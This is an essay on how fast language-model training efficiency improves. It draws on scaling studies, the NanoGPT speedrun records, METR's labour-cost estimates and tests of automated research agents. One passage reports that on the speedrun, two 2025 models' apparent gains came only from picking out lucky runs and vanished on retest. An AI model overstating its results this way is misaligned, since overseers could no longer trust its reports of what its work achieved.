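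These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, far below every row in the last table. The team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two big changes still supplied most of it. Researchers have also spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap.

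The extrapolation may also underestimate the gain from the smaller changes. The team treats the difference between the modern Transformer's exponent (−0.093) and the early one's (−0.089) as negligible. But if that difference held from 10¹⁵ to 10²² operations, it would roughly double the combined gain from those changes.

### Newer techniques and better data

Critics object that the study tested only a handful of techniques. It left out many used in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, including mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of small subnetworks, multi-token prediction, and multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text it has read. It also left out the Muon optimizer and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues reply that their study stops at 2023 and that some later advances may also depend on scale. Their results therefore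 can't show whether large gains have become rarer since 2023.

The assumed mixture-of-experts gain affects even the estimate for the earlier period. Forethought cites two later studies, one that puts the gain at 7 for 10²² operations and one that puts it at 20 for 10²⁰. Both found that the gain grows with compute. Replacing the assumed gain of 2 with 7 would lower the Transformer's share of progress from 72 to 63 percent.

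The study also did not test better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested it by combining model designs and public text collections from different years. The designs ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo 2 (2025). The earliest collection contained web pages linked from Reddit, and the latest contained useful text that a trained classifier had selected from a much larger web crawl. Patel and Han trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

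Better data brought a 12.0-fold gain over the six years, and better designs and training methods brought a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured improvement from the oldest combination to the newest was about 15-fold. The ablations showed the same kind of shortfall.

The 3.7-fold gain from designs and methods equals about seven successive 1.2-fold gains in six years, or slightly more than one a year. This is a rough measure of how fast public ideas have improved small models. It leaves out anything companies kept secret and ideas that make large runs stable, which Patel and Han consider a main purpose of model research.

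Gains from data filtering could plausibly run out. Most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl, and Patel and Han point out that filtering can improve a fixed supply of text only so far. They also expect filtering to help large models less, because a large model can learn from mediocre text without wasting much capacity. Synthetic text might extend the supply, but they did not test this.

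### Estimates of the yearly rate

Researchers can also fit a trend to models that already exist. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting text (their loss). The paper's formula assumes that loss depends on model size and the amount of training text, and that each parameter and word becomes more effective by a fixed percentage every year. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

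This study credits the Transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, or about a fifth of all progress on a log scale. Its formula treats the Transformer's advantage as nearly constant and attributes other improvement to the passage of time. If that advantage grew as companies trained larger models, the formula would count the growth as a steady stream of small improvements, and one very large discovery could look like many modest ones.

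In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) moved beyond text prediction by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they estimated how much ability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. They based this estimate on models that Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes, but only three such families had enough data.

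| Family used to measure the effect of compute | Estimated algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|
| Llama | 5 times |
| Llama 2 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times |

Extra compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less than it improved the other two model families. If that is typical, compute explains less of the overall improvement and better methods explain more. The central estimate of algorithmic progress is a factor of about 6 a year, but estimates across the three families range from 1 to 50.

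In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead measured how quickly the training compute needed to match earlier models falls. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by ability and, within each group, drew a line through those that had used the least training compute of any so far. The median slope implies a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement gives about 60-fold. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

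Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that every month would multiply compute efficiency by 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also reports 16-fold to 26-fold progress in some less extreme groups.

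| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy tests, using public methods and data | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated from small models | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction across published models | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | General ability at the frontier | About 6 times |
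| MIRI | Catching up with an ability that already exists | 16 to 60 times |

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. A developer that is catching up can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold gain, but only if one ignores the compute used to train the larger model. Scher also includes reasoning and other post-training, which the 2024 study leaves out. And later developers have had more time to tune their models to popular benchmarks.

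The formulas also rest on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 study treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that if developers differ in skill, the true growth rate could be much higher or lower, perhaps by a factor of nine. Anson Ho, who led the statistical studies, calls this criticism potentially devastating. Epoch AI's best guess for the growth rate is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

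*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months, but argues that their agreement is partly misleading because the accounts behind the figures are quite different. One of the three is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

### Whether the rate changed after 2023

The low and high numbers in the table come from different methods, and Scher's data begin in 2023, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. The table therefore does not show an acceleration from 3 times a year before 2023 to 16 or more afterwards. The 2024 study looked for a change in speed only at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and found a pronounced speedup only around 2017.

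The benchmark study comes closest to showing a break after 2023. Growth in frontier ability nearly doubled, from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards. But when Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one in 38 percent of cases on average. Larger training runs and longer reasoning can also raise ability, so the faster growth need not come from better methods.

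Some evidence suggests that new ideas matter more than they used to. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers improved models from 2022 to 2024 largely by making them larger and training them on more data. He thinks algorithms have contributed more since then, and cites reinforcement learning, Muon and DeepSeek's latent attention. This is his judgement of the field and isn't based on a measured rate of progress.

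Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute grew little. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows only when training runs get larger, so it can't explain that improvement. The improvement must have come from better data, new methods or more computation per answer. None of the estimates shows a slowdown after 2023, but their error ranges are too wide to detect a moderate one.

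### Progress per unit of research effort

Steady progress can still hide falling productivity if research effort is growing. Economists describe the relationship with a number r, the returns to research. When all the effort spent so far doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2 to the power r. If r is 1, doubling total effort doubles efficiency. If r is 2, it quadruples it. When both grow at steady rates,

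r = log(yearly progress) / log(yearly growth in effort)

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho made estimates of this kind in 2024. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examined the question for AI in 2025. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r are very uncertain, with some below 1 and others above it. Whether automated research could sustain its own acceleration depends partly on whether r exceeds 1.

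Nobody observes research effort directly, so each estimate uses a proxy. Some models count only researchers' work, and others combine it with the compute used in experiments. The choice matters because the two can grow at different rates. Anthropic's staff grew 2.7-fold in a year, while its compute and infrastructure costs grew 4.3-fold. The table shows what r would be if the whole field's effort grew at either of these rates. The first row uses the MIT team's estimate of progress for very small models, and the last uses Epoch AI's best guess.

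| Yearly progress | r if effort grows 2.7-fold a year | r if effort grows 4.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 times | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Assuming threefold progress, r is above 1 if research input is measured by staff and below 1 if it is measured by compute costs. The assumed rate of progress affects r even more. According to Epoch AI, Eth and Davidson pointed out that existing estimates of r assume threefold progress, which they considered too low. Assuming tenfold progress instead roughly doubles r.

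Scale-dependent gains, by contrast, can make r appear higher than it is. If part of measured progress comes from training old designs with more compute, research effort accounts for less of it. Epoch AI finds that existing models of automated research leave this out. An estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun avoids the problem because the contest keeps the task and hardware fixed, but it covers only one small model.

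The formula in these studies assumes that ideas get harder to find, although the studies are often cited on that very question. In the formula, progress per unit of new effort equals r divided by all past effort, so research productivity halves whenever total past effort doubles, whether r is 0.5 or 3. In Jones's research equation, r is 1 divided by β, so any positive r means that difficulty rises as methods improve. Even when r is above 1, which means that efficiency grows faster than total effort, research productivity can still fall.

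A sharper test for recent years would be to estimate r separately before and after 2023. A clear drop would suggest that good ideas had become harder to find than the earlier trend implied. But estimates of yearly progress and the growth of effort are currently too uncertain to reveal anything but a very large drop.

### What the totals imply for cheap ideas

Even a precise estimate of r would not show whether cheap discoveries are disappearing, because total progress combines gains that cost very different amounts. A trend fitted to released models would look the same whether the gains came from six cheap improvements or from one company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on better data.

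The MIT team's gains can be combined with Barnett's costs for the years before 2023. The Transformer, whose published experiments would cost at most a few hundred dollars today, supplied 72 percent of the measured gain. The Chinchilla experiments would cost roughly $125,000 to $580,000 today but may have cost more than $1 million at 2022 prices. Most of the measured progress therefore came from an idea that was cheap to demonstrate, although its full benefit came only with expensive training runs.

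Ideas of this size are too rare to reveal a trend over a few years. The MIT study found two in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. If such ideas arrive at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in any three-year period is 58 percent. A gap since 2023 would therefore be unsurprising, and reasoning models may already count as another such idea.

Recent ideas may also look small because they are new. The Transformer's gain over an LSTM was about 77x at 2017 compute levels and well over 1,000x at 2023 levels, so a 2018 ranking of discoveries would have undervalued it. A 2025 method with a gain of 1.2x could likewise have a much larger gain in the larger training runs of 2030, or its gain could shrink, as some experiments suggest Muon's does.

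## Public records of improvement on fixed tasks

Estimates of total progress are uncertain partly because the models they compare differ in data, hardware and training budget. The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, keeps the data, hardware and target fixed. Its organisers publish the date, size and code of nearly every record-setting improvement. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to test AI agents on 19 of the improvements. The contest's history shows whether gains on one task have shrunk, and contestants can say roughly how long their improvements took to find.

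### How the speedrun works

Contestants train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text is 3.28 or lower. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 percent. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose copy of the smallest GPT-2 model reached it in 45 minutes. Contestants may change the model's design, the optimizer and the code that runs on the chips, but not the training text or its division into tokens. *modded-nanogpt* lists a January 2025 run that beat the record at the time but broke this rule by dividing the text differently.

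Results vary by chance, so contestants must repeat their runs and show that the average loss meets the target at a significance level of 0.01. Changes that only make the chips do the same mathematics faster are exempt. Four of these exempt records, numbers 22 to 25, probably had an average loss of 3.281, just above the limit. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, let them stand because he thought he had caused the error. After record 21 was set, he also changed the timing rules and updated the software, which raised that record's time from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes. Gains of a few tenths of a percent are therefore less certain than they appear in the official table.

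In May 2026, three students at Yale set a training speed record using an idea from a recent paper, as djdumpling (2026) describes in *modded nanoGPT WR*. In a Transformer's attention step, each token collects information from earlier tokens and from itself. The part it collects from itself repeats information that the model already carries forward, so the paper proposed subtracting it. When the students subtracted all of it, the model narrowly missed the target loss. They then let the model learn how much to subtract in each of its attention heads, the parallel units that do the collecting. This lowered the loss enough to drop 30 of 1,440 scheduled training steps. Without the learned subtraction, the shorter schedule failed, with a loss of 3.283. The change took about 15 lines of code and cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, or by 0.7 percent.

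### Where the improvements came from

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records in April 2026. By then, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher judged where each idea came from, with help from an AI coding tool.

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or software library | A new version of FlashAttention | 6.7 times |
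| Adapted | An existing idea with significant changes | Shortcuts between layers, borrowed from image models | 3.0 times |
| Invented | The core idea began in the contest | Muon | 1.6 times |

Most of the first 20 records used known techniques, and Muon was the only invention among them. From January 2025, a third of the 57 records, or about 19, were inventions, but their gains were small. Muon's first record gave a gain of 1.26x and all the inventions together gave 1.6x, so the later ones gave about 1.27x combined, hardly more than Muon alone.

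METR also judged how obvious each idea was. The more obvious ones accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. One contestant cut the time by 30 percent mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Less obvious ideas, such as a new form of attention in record 58, brought smaller gains but kept appearing after large gains had become rare.

The dated records show when the large gains stopped. Five of them pass the threshold of 1.2.

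| Record | Date | Main changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | Better learning rate, rotary encoding of word positions | 1.43 |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon | 1.26 |
| 5 | October 2024 | Several newer design features | 1.47 |
| 9 | November 2024 | Shortcuts between layers and other changes | 1.32 |
| 12 | November 2024 | The new software library for attention | 1.43 |

Together, these five records gave a fivefold speedup, which is nearly half of all progress up to March 2026 on a log scale. The last of them was set on 19 November 2024. Records 2, 5 and 9 each combine several changes, so fewer than five single ideas may have produced a gain of 1.2.

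A lull in new records, however, may only mean that few people are trying, so a test for depletion has to measure effort as well as time. After allowing for the timing changes, the record fell by only about 7 percent between late January and late August 2025, then halved over the next seven months. Much of the early recovery came from a single person, who set nine of the 16 records between mid-July and early October 2025. By June 2026, the record had reached 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026).

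### What a 1 percent gain costs

In July 2026, METR estimated that effort. It first interviewed two people who had contributed 25 records between them and asked about six of these in detail.

| Record | Cut in training time | Hours of work | Hours per 1 percent | Inspired by outside papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 | No |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 | Yes |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 | Yes |
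| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 | No |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 | No |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 | |

Contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 58, one contestant tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one worked. Computing cost little by comparison, at $3,000 to $4,000 per person for all their records.

To cover the other records, METR had a language model read the code changes, discussions and logs and estimate how many hours each improvement would take one experienced engineer. The model's average was 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1 percent improvement. On the six records above, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. This gives about 16 hours per 1 percent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. The two methods agree partly because METR adjusted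 the model's estimates to fit the contributors'. The correction has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62, so the cost could plausibly be from $1,600 to $3,900.

Each gain is a percentage of the training time at that point, so halving the time takes about 69 gains of 1 percent. Up to record 19, in January 2025, contestants spent about $50,000 worth of labour on progress equal to about 265 of these 1 percent gains, or roughly $200 per gain. Over the next 15 months, they spent about $200,000 on progress equal to 84 gains, or roughly $2,400 per gain. The cost per gain stayed about level during those 15 months, while the training time more than halved.

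The total was about $250,000 for 1,650 hours, well below $1 million. The entire series of records was therefore cheap to produce by the fixed-dollar test, not counting the earlier research it used.

### Why a flat cost implies a β near zero

With training speed as A in the Jones research equation, each doubling of speed multiplies the effort needed for a 1 percent gain by 2ᵝ. Speed doubled as the record time fell from 3 to 1.5 minutes.

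| β | Cost of a 1% gain at 3 minutes | Cost of a 1% gain at 1.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 0.5 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |

If the cost is flat, 2ᵝ is 1 and β is 0, so constant effort would bring constant percentage progress, with no sign of depletion. METR found this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

The evidence that the work per record has stayed flat is also weak. It rests largely on the language model's estimates, which show no trend from earlier to later records but agree poorly with what the contributors reported. For record 46, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work and the model estimated about seven. Random numbers scattered around 13 hours would also show no trend. The correction of 1.58 can't reveal a trend either, because all six records it is based on fall between records 34 and 58.

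A more serious problem is that the model's input included the code that worked but little of what failed. If contestants needed ten attempts per success in early 2025 and twenty a year later, the finished code might look much the same. The model's instructions included allowing for dead ends and noted that later code was harder to work with, which should have raised its later estimates. The interviews provide some independent support for the estimates, since neither contributor thought that finding improvements had become quicker or slower with experience. Even so, a 40 percent rise in the true effort per improvement could easily have gone undetected, and would put β at about 0.5.

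Including the earlier period gives a very different estimate of β, about 1.4, which indicates strong depletion. This estimate compares the midpoints of the two periods on a log scale. At the second midpoint, the code was about six times as fast as at the first, and a 1 percent gain cost about 12 times as much. METR leaves out the first period because contestants were mostly copying techniques at that time that other people had paid to develop.

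The language model's estimates seem to fit this explanation. It estimated about two hours per 1 percent for an imported change and about eight times as much for an invented one, so a shift from importing to inventing could explain most of the jump in hours per 1 percent. However, METR had told the model that invented techniques take more exploration than imported ones, so part of the difference came from that instruction. The contributors' own figures don't show the same difference. The three records inspired by outside papers took 17 hours per 1 percent, and the other three took 13. Most of the easy imports had already been made by then, and the contributors said they spent much of their time on tuning.

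### Signs of depletion

Both interviewees said that fewer ideas remained. They had kept pace because their tools and intuition had improved. METR also thinks that contestants now submit smaller changes because large improvements have become harder to find. Some of the shrinkage comes from measuring improvements in seconds, since a 1 percent improvement saves 1.8 seconds on a three-minute run but only 0.8 seconds on an 80-second run.

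The Yale students' experience is consistent with this. They tried a couple of dozen changes to get their 0.7 percent, and about a third of their ideas failed on the first test. When they let training adjust the strength of the model's attention, every setting returned to almost its old value within 200 steps. A training schedule that began with shorter passages of text saved time on each step but lost more time whenever the software had to recompile. djdumpling concludes that the existing code is very hard to improve by replacing one of its parts, because skilled people have spent months tuning each one. The one change that worked was an addition, so it didn't have to outperform a part that was already tuned.

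The cost can therefore stay flat even as ideas become scarcer, if the people looking for them get better at finding them. Contestants can keep improving their tools, but this may not always offset the loss of easy ideas.

### How large gains can disappear while returns hold steady

The return on an hour of research depends on how often ideas arrive and how much each one adds. Suppose researchers search for 288 hours and find one idea that makes training 1.2 times as fast. In the next 288 hours they find 18 ideas that each cut training time by 1 percent. Combined, these also make training about 1.2 times as fast, so the return per hour is the same, but the number of large finds has dropped from one to zero.

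Since record 19, the speedrun has looked like the second of these periods. No record since then has cut the training time by more than 8 percent, a gain of less than 1.09. All five gains above 1.2 came in roughly the first 330 hours of work, and none came in the next 1,300 hours or so. Progress on this task remained cheap even after the large steps stopped. At $2,500 per 1 percent, contestants could still reach a combined gain of 1.2 for about $45,000, and a combined gain of 3 for about $270,000.

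The disappearance of large steps is weaker evidence about discovery than it looks, because contestants invented only one of the five, Muon. If a single invention of that size were equally likely to arrive in any of the 1,650 hours, it would have a one in five chance of arriving in the first 330. Contestants borrowed the other four, so those steps show how quickly they used up the known techniques available to them.

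The way contestants submit their work also affects the size of each improvement. Anyone who beats the record has a reason to post the result before somebody else does, so work that might fill one research paper can appear as several small records. Contestants improved Muon in records 4 and 6, replaced its central calculation in record 38 and added a new variant of it in record 41. If a laboratory had released all these changes together, they would have looked like one larger discovery.

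### Other long-running records

In August 2026, METR compared the speedrun with six other public series that track improvement on a fixed problem. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

| Series | What it measures | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Training time of a small language model | Little from January to August 2025, regular since |
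| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on one chip | Latest accepted record cut the time by about 23 percent, not unusual for the series |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial planning program on fixed hardware | 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent in its releases of 2022 to 2025 |
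| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public library of planning problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020, no rising rate since |
| Matrix multiplication | Lowest proven growth in the number of steps | Large advances up to 1990, tiny ones since 2010 |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |

Progress on matrix multiplication has slowed the most. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n to the power ω (omega) steps for large n, and mathematicians try to prove lower values of ω. They reduced it from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 took it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713. Considering only the exponent, the first reduction would cut the number of steps for a table with 1,000 rows about 20-fold, and the second would cut it by less than 2 percent. The exponent can't fall below 2, because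 any method has to read all the numbers in the tables, but the current value is still well above that limit.

Gurobi solves planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send to each depot. Its four releases together made it about 1.4 times as fast, a gain of roughly 9 percent a year. According to a 2013 survey quoted by METR, some programs of this kind had doubled in speed every year. The survey covered selected programs, so this comparison may overstate the slowdown.

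Stockfish has improved at about the same pace for 13 years. Each year's version leads the last by about 50 rating points, which means it scores about 57 percent against it. In the CIFAR-10 contest, an AI system recently cut the record time by 23 percent, a large step equal to a speedup of about 1.3 times.

So a fixed task can run into sharply diminishing returns, but it can also go a decade or more without doing so. These six series show progress per year, with no estimate of the hours of work behind it. Stockfish's steady progress would mean that improvements became harder to find if the number of people and computers working on it had multiplied, and that the supply of ideas was stable if it had not. Of the seven series, only the speedrun has even a rough estimate of how much effort new ideas take.

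METR tested whether AI tools had sped up discovery by looking for a change of slope around January 2026. It found no clear acceleration in any of the seven records. The same approach did detect large changes elsewhere. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, many of them with signs of AI involvement. If better tools are making new optimizations cheaper to find, the effect on these public records is still too small to see. However, Gurobi releases only one version a year, and the Hutter Prize record changes too rarely to show a trend.

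### Small models, volunteers and borrowed research

The speedrun trains a model of about 124 million parameters for less than 90 seconds, which limits what contestants can discover. djdumpling reports that four newer optimizers failed partly because they keep slow-moving averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the whole run is shorter than that. One of them averages over tens of thousands of steps. Such a method might help in a commercial training run. The contest also misses ideas whose gains appear only in larger models. Because it fixes the training text, it excludes better data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress in small models.

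Some winning tricks, however, are useful only in the contest. *modded-nanogpt* quotes Jordan's view that some methods are unlikely to work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the model. Contestants have also tuned the last 200 steps of training very closely to the target of 3.28, and those settings may be useless for any other target.

Still, many of the early gains carried over to somewhat larger models. A second track of the contest uses a model with 350 million parameters, which Karpathy's code took 5.8 hours to train. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the small model's recipe and trained the larger model in 29.3 minutes, about 12 times faster. The small model's speedup was then about 15-fold. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported that many recent improvements to nanochat, his project for training small chat models cheaply, came from the speedrun.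 He could match the largest GPT-2 for about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 it cost to train in 2019. Cheaper hardware and better data account for part of that saving.

The labour estimate is uncertain for other reasons. Most of these contestants were unpaid, so the $150 an hour is an assumption, and people who work for fun may choose different problems from those an employer would set. One of the two interviewees told METR that he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which the estimates for single records leave out. Spread over his 18 records, those hours would add about 28 to each, more than doubling the average of 24. METR also could not count people who tried but never set a record. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90 percent of the speedup, which suggests there is no large hidden workforce, but unsuccessful contestants would not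 appear among the 38.

The contest's costs also leave out earlier research. The Yale students needed somebody else's paper, and the hours spent on that paper aren't counted. The early records therefore look much cheaper than the ideas in them were, and $2,500 per 1 percent is a lower limit on the cost to the research community, even for recent records. If the contest now relies less on outside papers, as METR's classification suggests, its full cost per gain has risen more slowly than the labour estimates imply, because the uncounted part was largest at the start.

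### Discoveries that companies do not publish

All the evidence from contests is public, but the best-funded researchers work at companies that have good reasons to keep their methods secret. METR considers it quite plausible that AI laboratories are finding efficiency improvements at a growing rate without disclosing them. Companies do occasionally announce a result. OpenAI reported that work by one of its models had improved the efficiency of its text generation by more than 15 percent, a bigger step than any speedrun record since January 2025. Such announcements show that these gains exist, but they can't be used to estimate how many others companies have kept secret.

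If researchers become more secretive, the number of published discoveries could fall even if the number made doesn't. Suppose they make ten large, cheap discoveries every year but publish eight in 2022 and only three in 2026. The public count would fall by more than 60 percent while the rate of discovery stayed the same. Nobody knows what share is really published, so a decline in published discoveries can't by itself show that large ideas are running out.

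Secrecy may have affected even the speedrun, where every accepted record is public. Its contestants made their fastest progress by copying published techniques. If companies publish fewer of their best ideas, contestants have less to copy and must invent more, and the large improvements disappear. The shift from copying to inventing after January 2025 could have happened because contestants had used up the older literature or because fewer new papers were appearing. Companies may already have known about some of the later inventions.

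Outsiders may also be working with weaker tools. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, it said it had limited the model's effectiveness for frontier AI development, including pretraining. If employees can use versions without such limits, a public contest will understate how much AI tools have lowered the cost of discovery inside the companies.

In principle, outsiders could compare gains in public contests with gains in released models, which also use companies' secret methods, to estimate how much those methods contribute. METR cites two analyses estimating that the efficiency of training small GPT-2 models has grown by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019, compared with central estimates of 6 to 10 a year for frontier models. But better data, post-training and gains that grow with model size all widen that gap, and no study has yet separated their effects from those of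 secret methods.

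## Automated researchers searching for remaining gains

Automated researchers offer another test of whether cheap gains remain. These AI agents propose, run and judge experiments with little human direction, and they can try hundreds of ideas in a few days. If well-known training code still contained large, easy improvements, they ought to find some. If they find none, the gains may have run out, or the agents may be unable to come up with the ones that are left.

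### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, with the harder-to-find ones higher up. People can reach every apple, while an agent picks more apples for the same money but only up to a certain height. The share of all possible improvements within the agent's reach is λ (lambda).

Let x be the money spent on the agent and y the money spent on people. The rates at which they find gains that nobody has taken yet are a for the agent and h for people. Then

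gains remaining = λ · exp(−ax − hy) + (1 − λ) · exp(−hy)

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, to the power z. The first term covers gains that either can find, and the second covers gains that only people can find. Spending on the agent shrinks the first term but not the second.

The cheapest plan is to start with the agent and switch to people once an extra dollar would find just as much when spent on them. That point comes when spending on the agent reaches

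x = (1/a) · ln[λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h)]

If λa is no larger than h, people are the better buy from the start.

Suppose the agent can reach half of the gains (λ = 0.5) and finds them three times as fast as people for the same money (a = 3, h = 1). At first, the agent finds gains at a rate of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 1 for people. The switching point is ln(2)/3, or 0.231 units of spending. By then the agent has found half of what it can reach, so 75 percent of all gains remain and both rates have fallen to 0.75. More spending on the agent alone could never reduce the remaining gains below 50 percent.

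People working alone would have needed 0.288 units to reach the point where 75 percent of the gains remain, so the agent saves a fifth of the cost. If the agent continued past the switching point, people with the same budget would catch up with it at 0.48 units, when 62 percent of the gains remain.

A run's findings also depend on who searched before it. The table shows how many percentage points of the original gains another 0.231 units would yield in this example.

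| Earlier work | Found by the agent | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 20.6 |
| 1 unit spent on people | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.231 units spent on the same agent | 12.5 | 15.5 |

People find both easy and hard gains, so earlier human work reduces what an agent run and further human work would find by the same proportion. An earlier agent run removes only easy gains, so a second run finds half as much as the first and less than people would. If one run is worth a week of human work, two runs are therefore worth less than two weeks.

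A better model can find gains that the previous one could not, which starts a new burst of progress. Suppose that after the first run a new agent arrives that works at the same rate but can reach 70 percent of the original gains. The best choice is to spend 0.366 units on it, which cuts the share of gains remaining from 75 to 45 percent, lower than the old agent could have brought it. After that, spending on people again yields more. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than this, partly because companies release new models often and people also use AI in their own work.

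The model leaves out the size of a gain, which matters a great deal for cheap, high-impact discoveries. It counts all apples the same, and a large one could hang high or low. The tree also grows no new apples, whereas in practice a discovery such as Muon gave contestants several new things to tune. Because the model defines a low apple as one that an agent finds easy, nobody can tell in advance which gains are within reach. Cunningham and Shetty read the evidence only loosely, putting the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

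### METR's runs on the speedrun

In 2025, agents had trouble even copying improvements that people had already made. Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code for one NanoGPT record and asked them to reproduce the next one, with or without hints. Agents using models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 struggled even with detailed hints.

By early 2026, METR counted four official records that credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four agents were specialized research and optimization systems rather than general coding assistants. Their contributions were small and fairly routine. Cunningham and Shetty describe one that replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2 percent, and another that merged two chip operations, for a gain of about 0.9 percent.

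In July 2026, METR proposed comparing such gains with human work by measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement on a problem. In the apple-picking example, that is 0.48 units. METR tested six models on the speedrun, with 32 H100 chips for experiments and a limit of $10,000 and five days per run. The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trains the speedrun's model in 85.56 seconds. For the human side of the comparison, METR used its estimate of $2,500 in labour per 1 percent improvement.

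When METR retested the final code from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, it was no faster than the code the models had started from. Their apparent progress came from picking out lucky runs. Two newer models found real improvements.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement after repeated tests | About 1% | About 1.5% |
| Share of it that the contest's maintainer would accept | About 50% | About 60% |
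| Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| Horizon if 1% costs people $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Horizon if 1% costs people $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the central horizons equal about 15 and 22 hours of human work, less than either of Cunningham and Shetty's earlier guesses. Past its horizon, an agent costs more than people would to reach the same total gain. Opus 4.8 ended with an improvement that people could have made for about $3,750.

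The horizons depend heavily on the human cost, as the table shows, and that cost is very uncertain. The two models' ranking reverses at a human cost of $1,000 per 1 percent. The highest horizon also exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run, so METR could not have observed that crossing. The size of the improvement is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on an estimate of human labour.

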